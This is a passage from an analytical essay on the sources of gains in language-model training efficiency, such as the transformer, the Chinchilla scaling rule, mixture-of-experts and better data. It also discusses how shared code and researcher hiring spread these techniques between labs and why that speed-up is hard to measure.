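where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the amount of computing, and 1.9 is the error that no model could avoid. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly more computing reduces the rest. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer in the style of 2017 and 0.093 for a modern one. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows in proportion to

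$$C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{0.28}$$

so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computing budget grows tenfold. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, which means that the improvements since 2017 save roughly the same proportion at every size.

The second big advance is the Chinchilla rule. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied that a developer with ten times as much computing should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind found in 2022 that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. For the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues calculate these gains:

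| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| OpenAI's scaling rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Together | About 3,360 |

Gains multiply, so the fair way to divide up the total is by logarithms. The first two changes then account for 88% of it.

The totals are very uncertain because 2023 budgets were more than 10,000 times larger than those of the experiments. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The earlier study behind the eight-month figure found a total of 22,000. But the two big advances accounted for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

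The Chinchilla rule is a nearly pure example of a technique that labs can learn from a paper alone, because it fits in a sentence and requires no new code. The transformer is a less clear example, because Google released code along with the paper in 2017, and its inventors later took their experience to other companies.

Large advances may also depend less on the details that code and people supply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. But if a small improvement like Muon saves a lab 10% of its computing, the wrong step size can cancel the whole saving. This gives some support to the idea that code and people matter most for smaller improvements.

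However, training efficiency is a narrow measure of progress. It leaves out the time FlashAttention saves, the software that splits a model across many chips, and reasoning models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as equivalent to about ten times as much pretraining compute. Also, only developers who can train at a large scale get the transformer's largest gains. With a budget of $10^{16}$ operations, tiny by current standards, all the progress Gundlach and colleagues counted improves efficiency by a factor of only about 20. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed helped BigScience and other teams train far larger models, so part of these teams' benefit from the transformer came from shared code.

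Mixture-of-experts models may be another exception. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains, which grew with the amount of computing. These models are hard to train efficiently without specialised software like Megatron Core. If the higher figures are right, such software has helped spread one of the largest advances since the transformer.

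Better training data could matter even more. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment that combined public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gain from data may be smaller for large models, which can make better use of mediocre text. But labs rarely publish how they choose their data, so if data remains important at the frontier, hiring a lab's researchers may be one of the few ways for a competitor to learn its methods.

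### Why nobody has measured the saving

The time saved by shared code or hiring is the difference between how long a lab took to adopt a technique and how long it would have taken without that help, which nobody can observe. For example, Jordan's code was available when Moonshot started using Muon, so there is no record of how long Moonshot would have taken without it. Comparing Muon with a technique that had no public code doesn't solve this problem, because the techniques also differ in usefulness, difficulty and fame.

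A library can also add a technique because it is already in demand. Hugging Face added GRPO to TRL when developers wanted it, so a study that found faster adoption after a technique entered a library might only be measuring the technique's popularity. Similarly, a company may hire a researcher because it already plans to use their ideas. Singh and Agrawal's study of inventors deals with much of this problem, but they counted how often companies used recruits' ideas, not how many months sooner they did so.

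The time saved is also hard to measure because outsiders usually see when a lab releases a model, but not when its researchers first heard of a technique, tried it or decided to use it.

A lottery could solve the first two problems for code. A conference could ask authors to volunteer, then delay releasing the code for a randomly chosen half of their papers by six months. But the study would have to be very large. Suppose shared code saves two months on average, and lags typically vary by about six months either way (the standard deviation). By the usual formula, the researchers would need about 140 techniques in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only techniques that labs went on to use would count. Since labs ignore most published methods, the conference would probably have to include thousands of papers.

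A change in the law like Michigan's could substitute for an experiment that randomly assigned researchers to employers, which nobody can run. Britain may provide such a change if the government restricts non-competes. If DeepMind's staff in London could suddenly join competitors without waiting up to a year, economists could check whether DeepMind's techniques reached other labs sooner. They would still need those labs to disclose when they started using each technique, which the labs have little reason to do.
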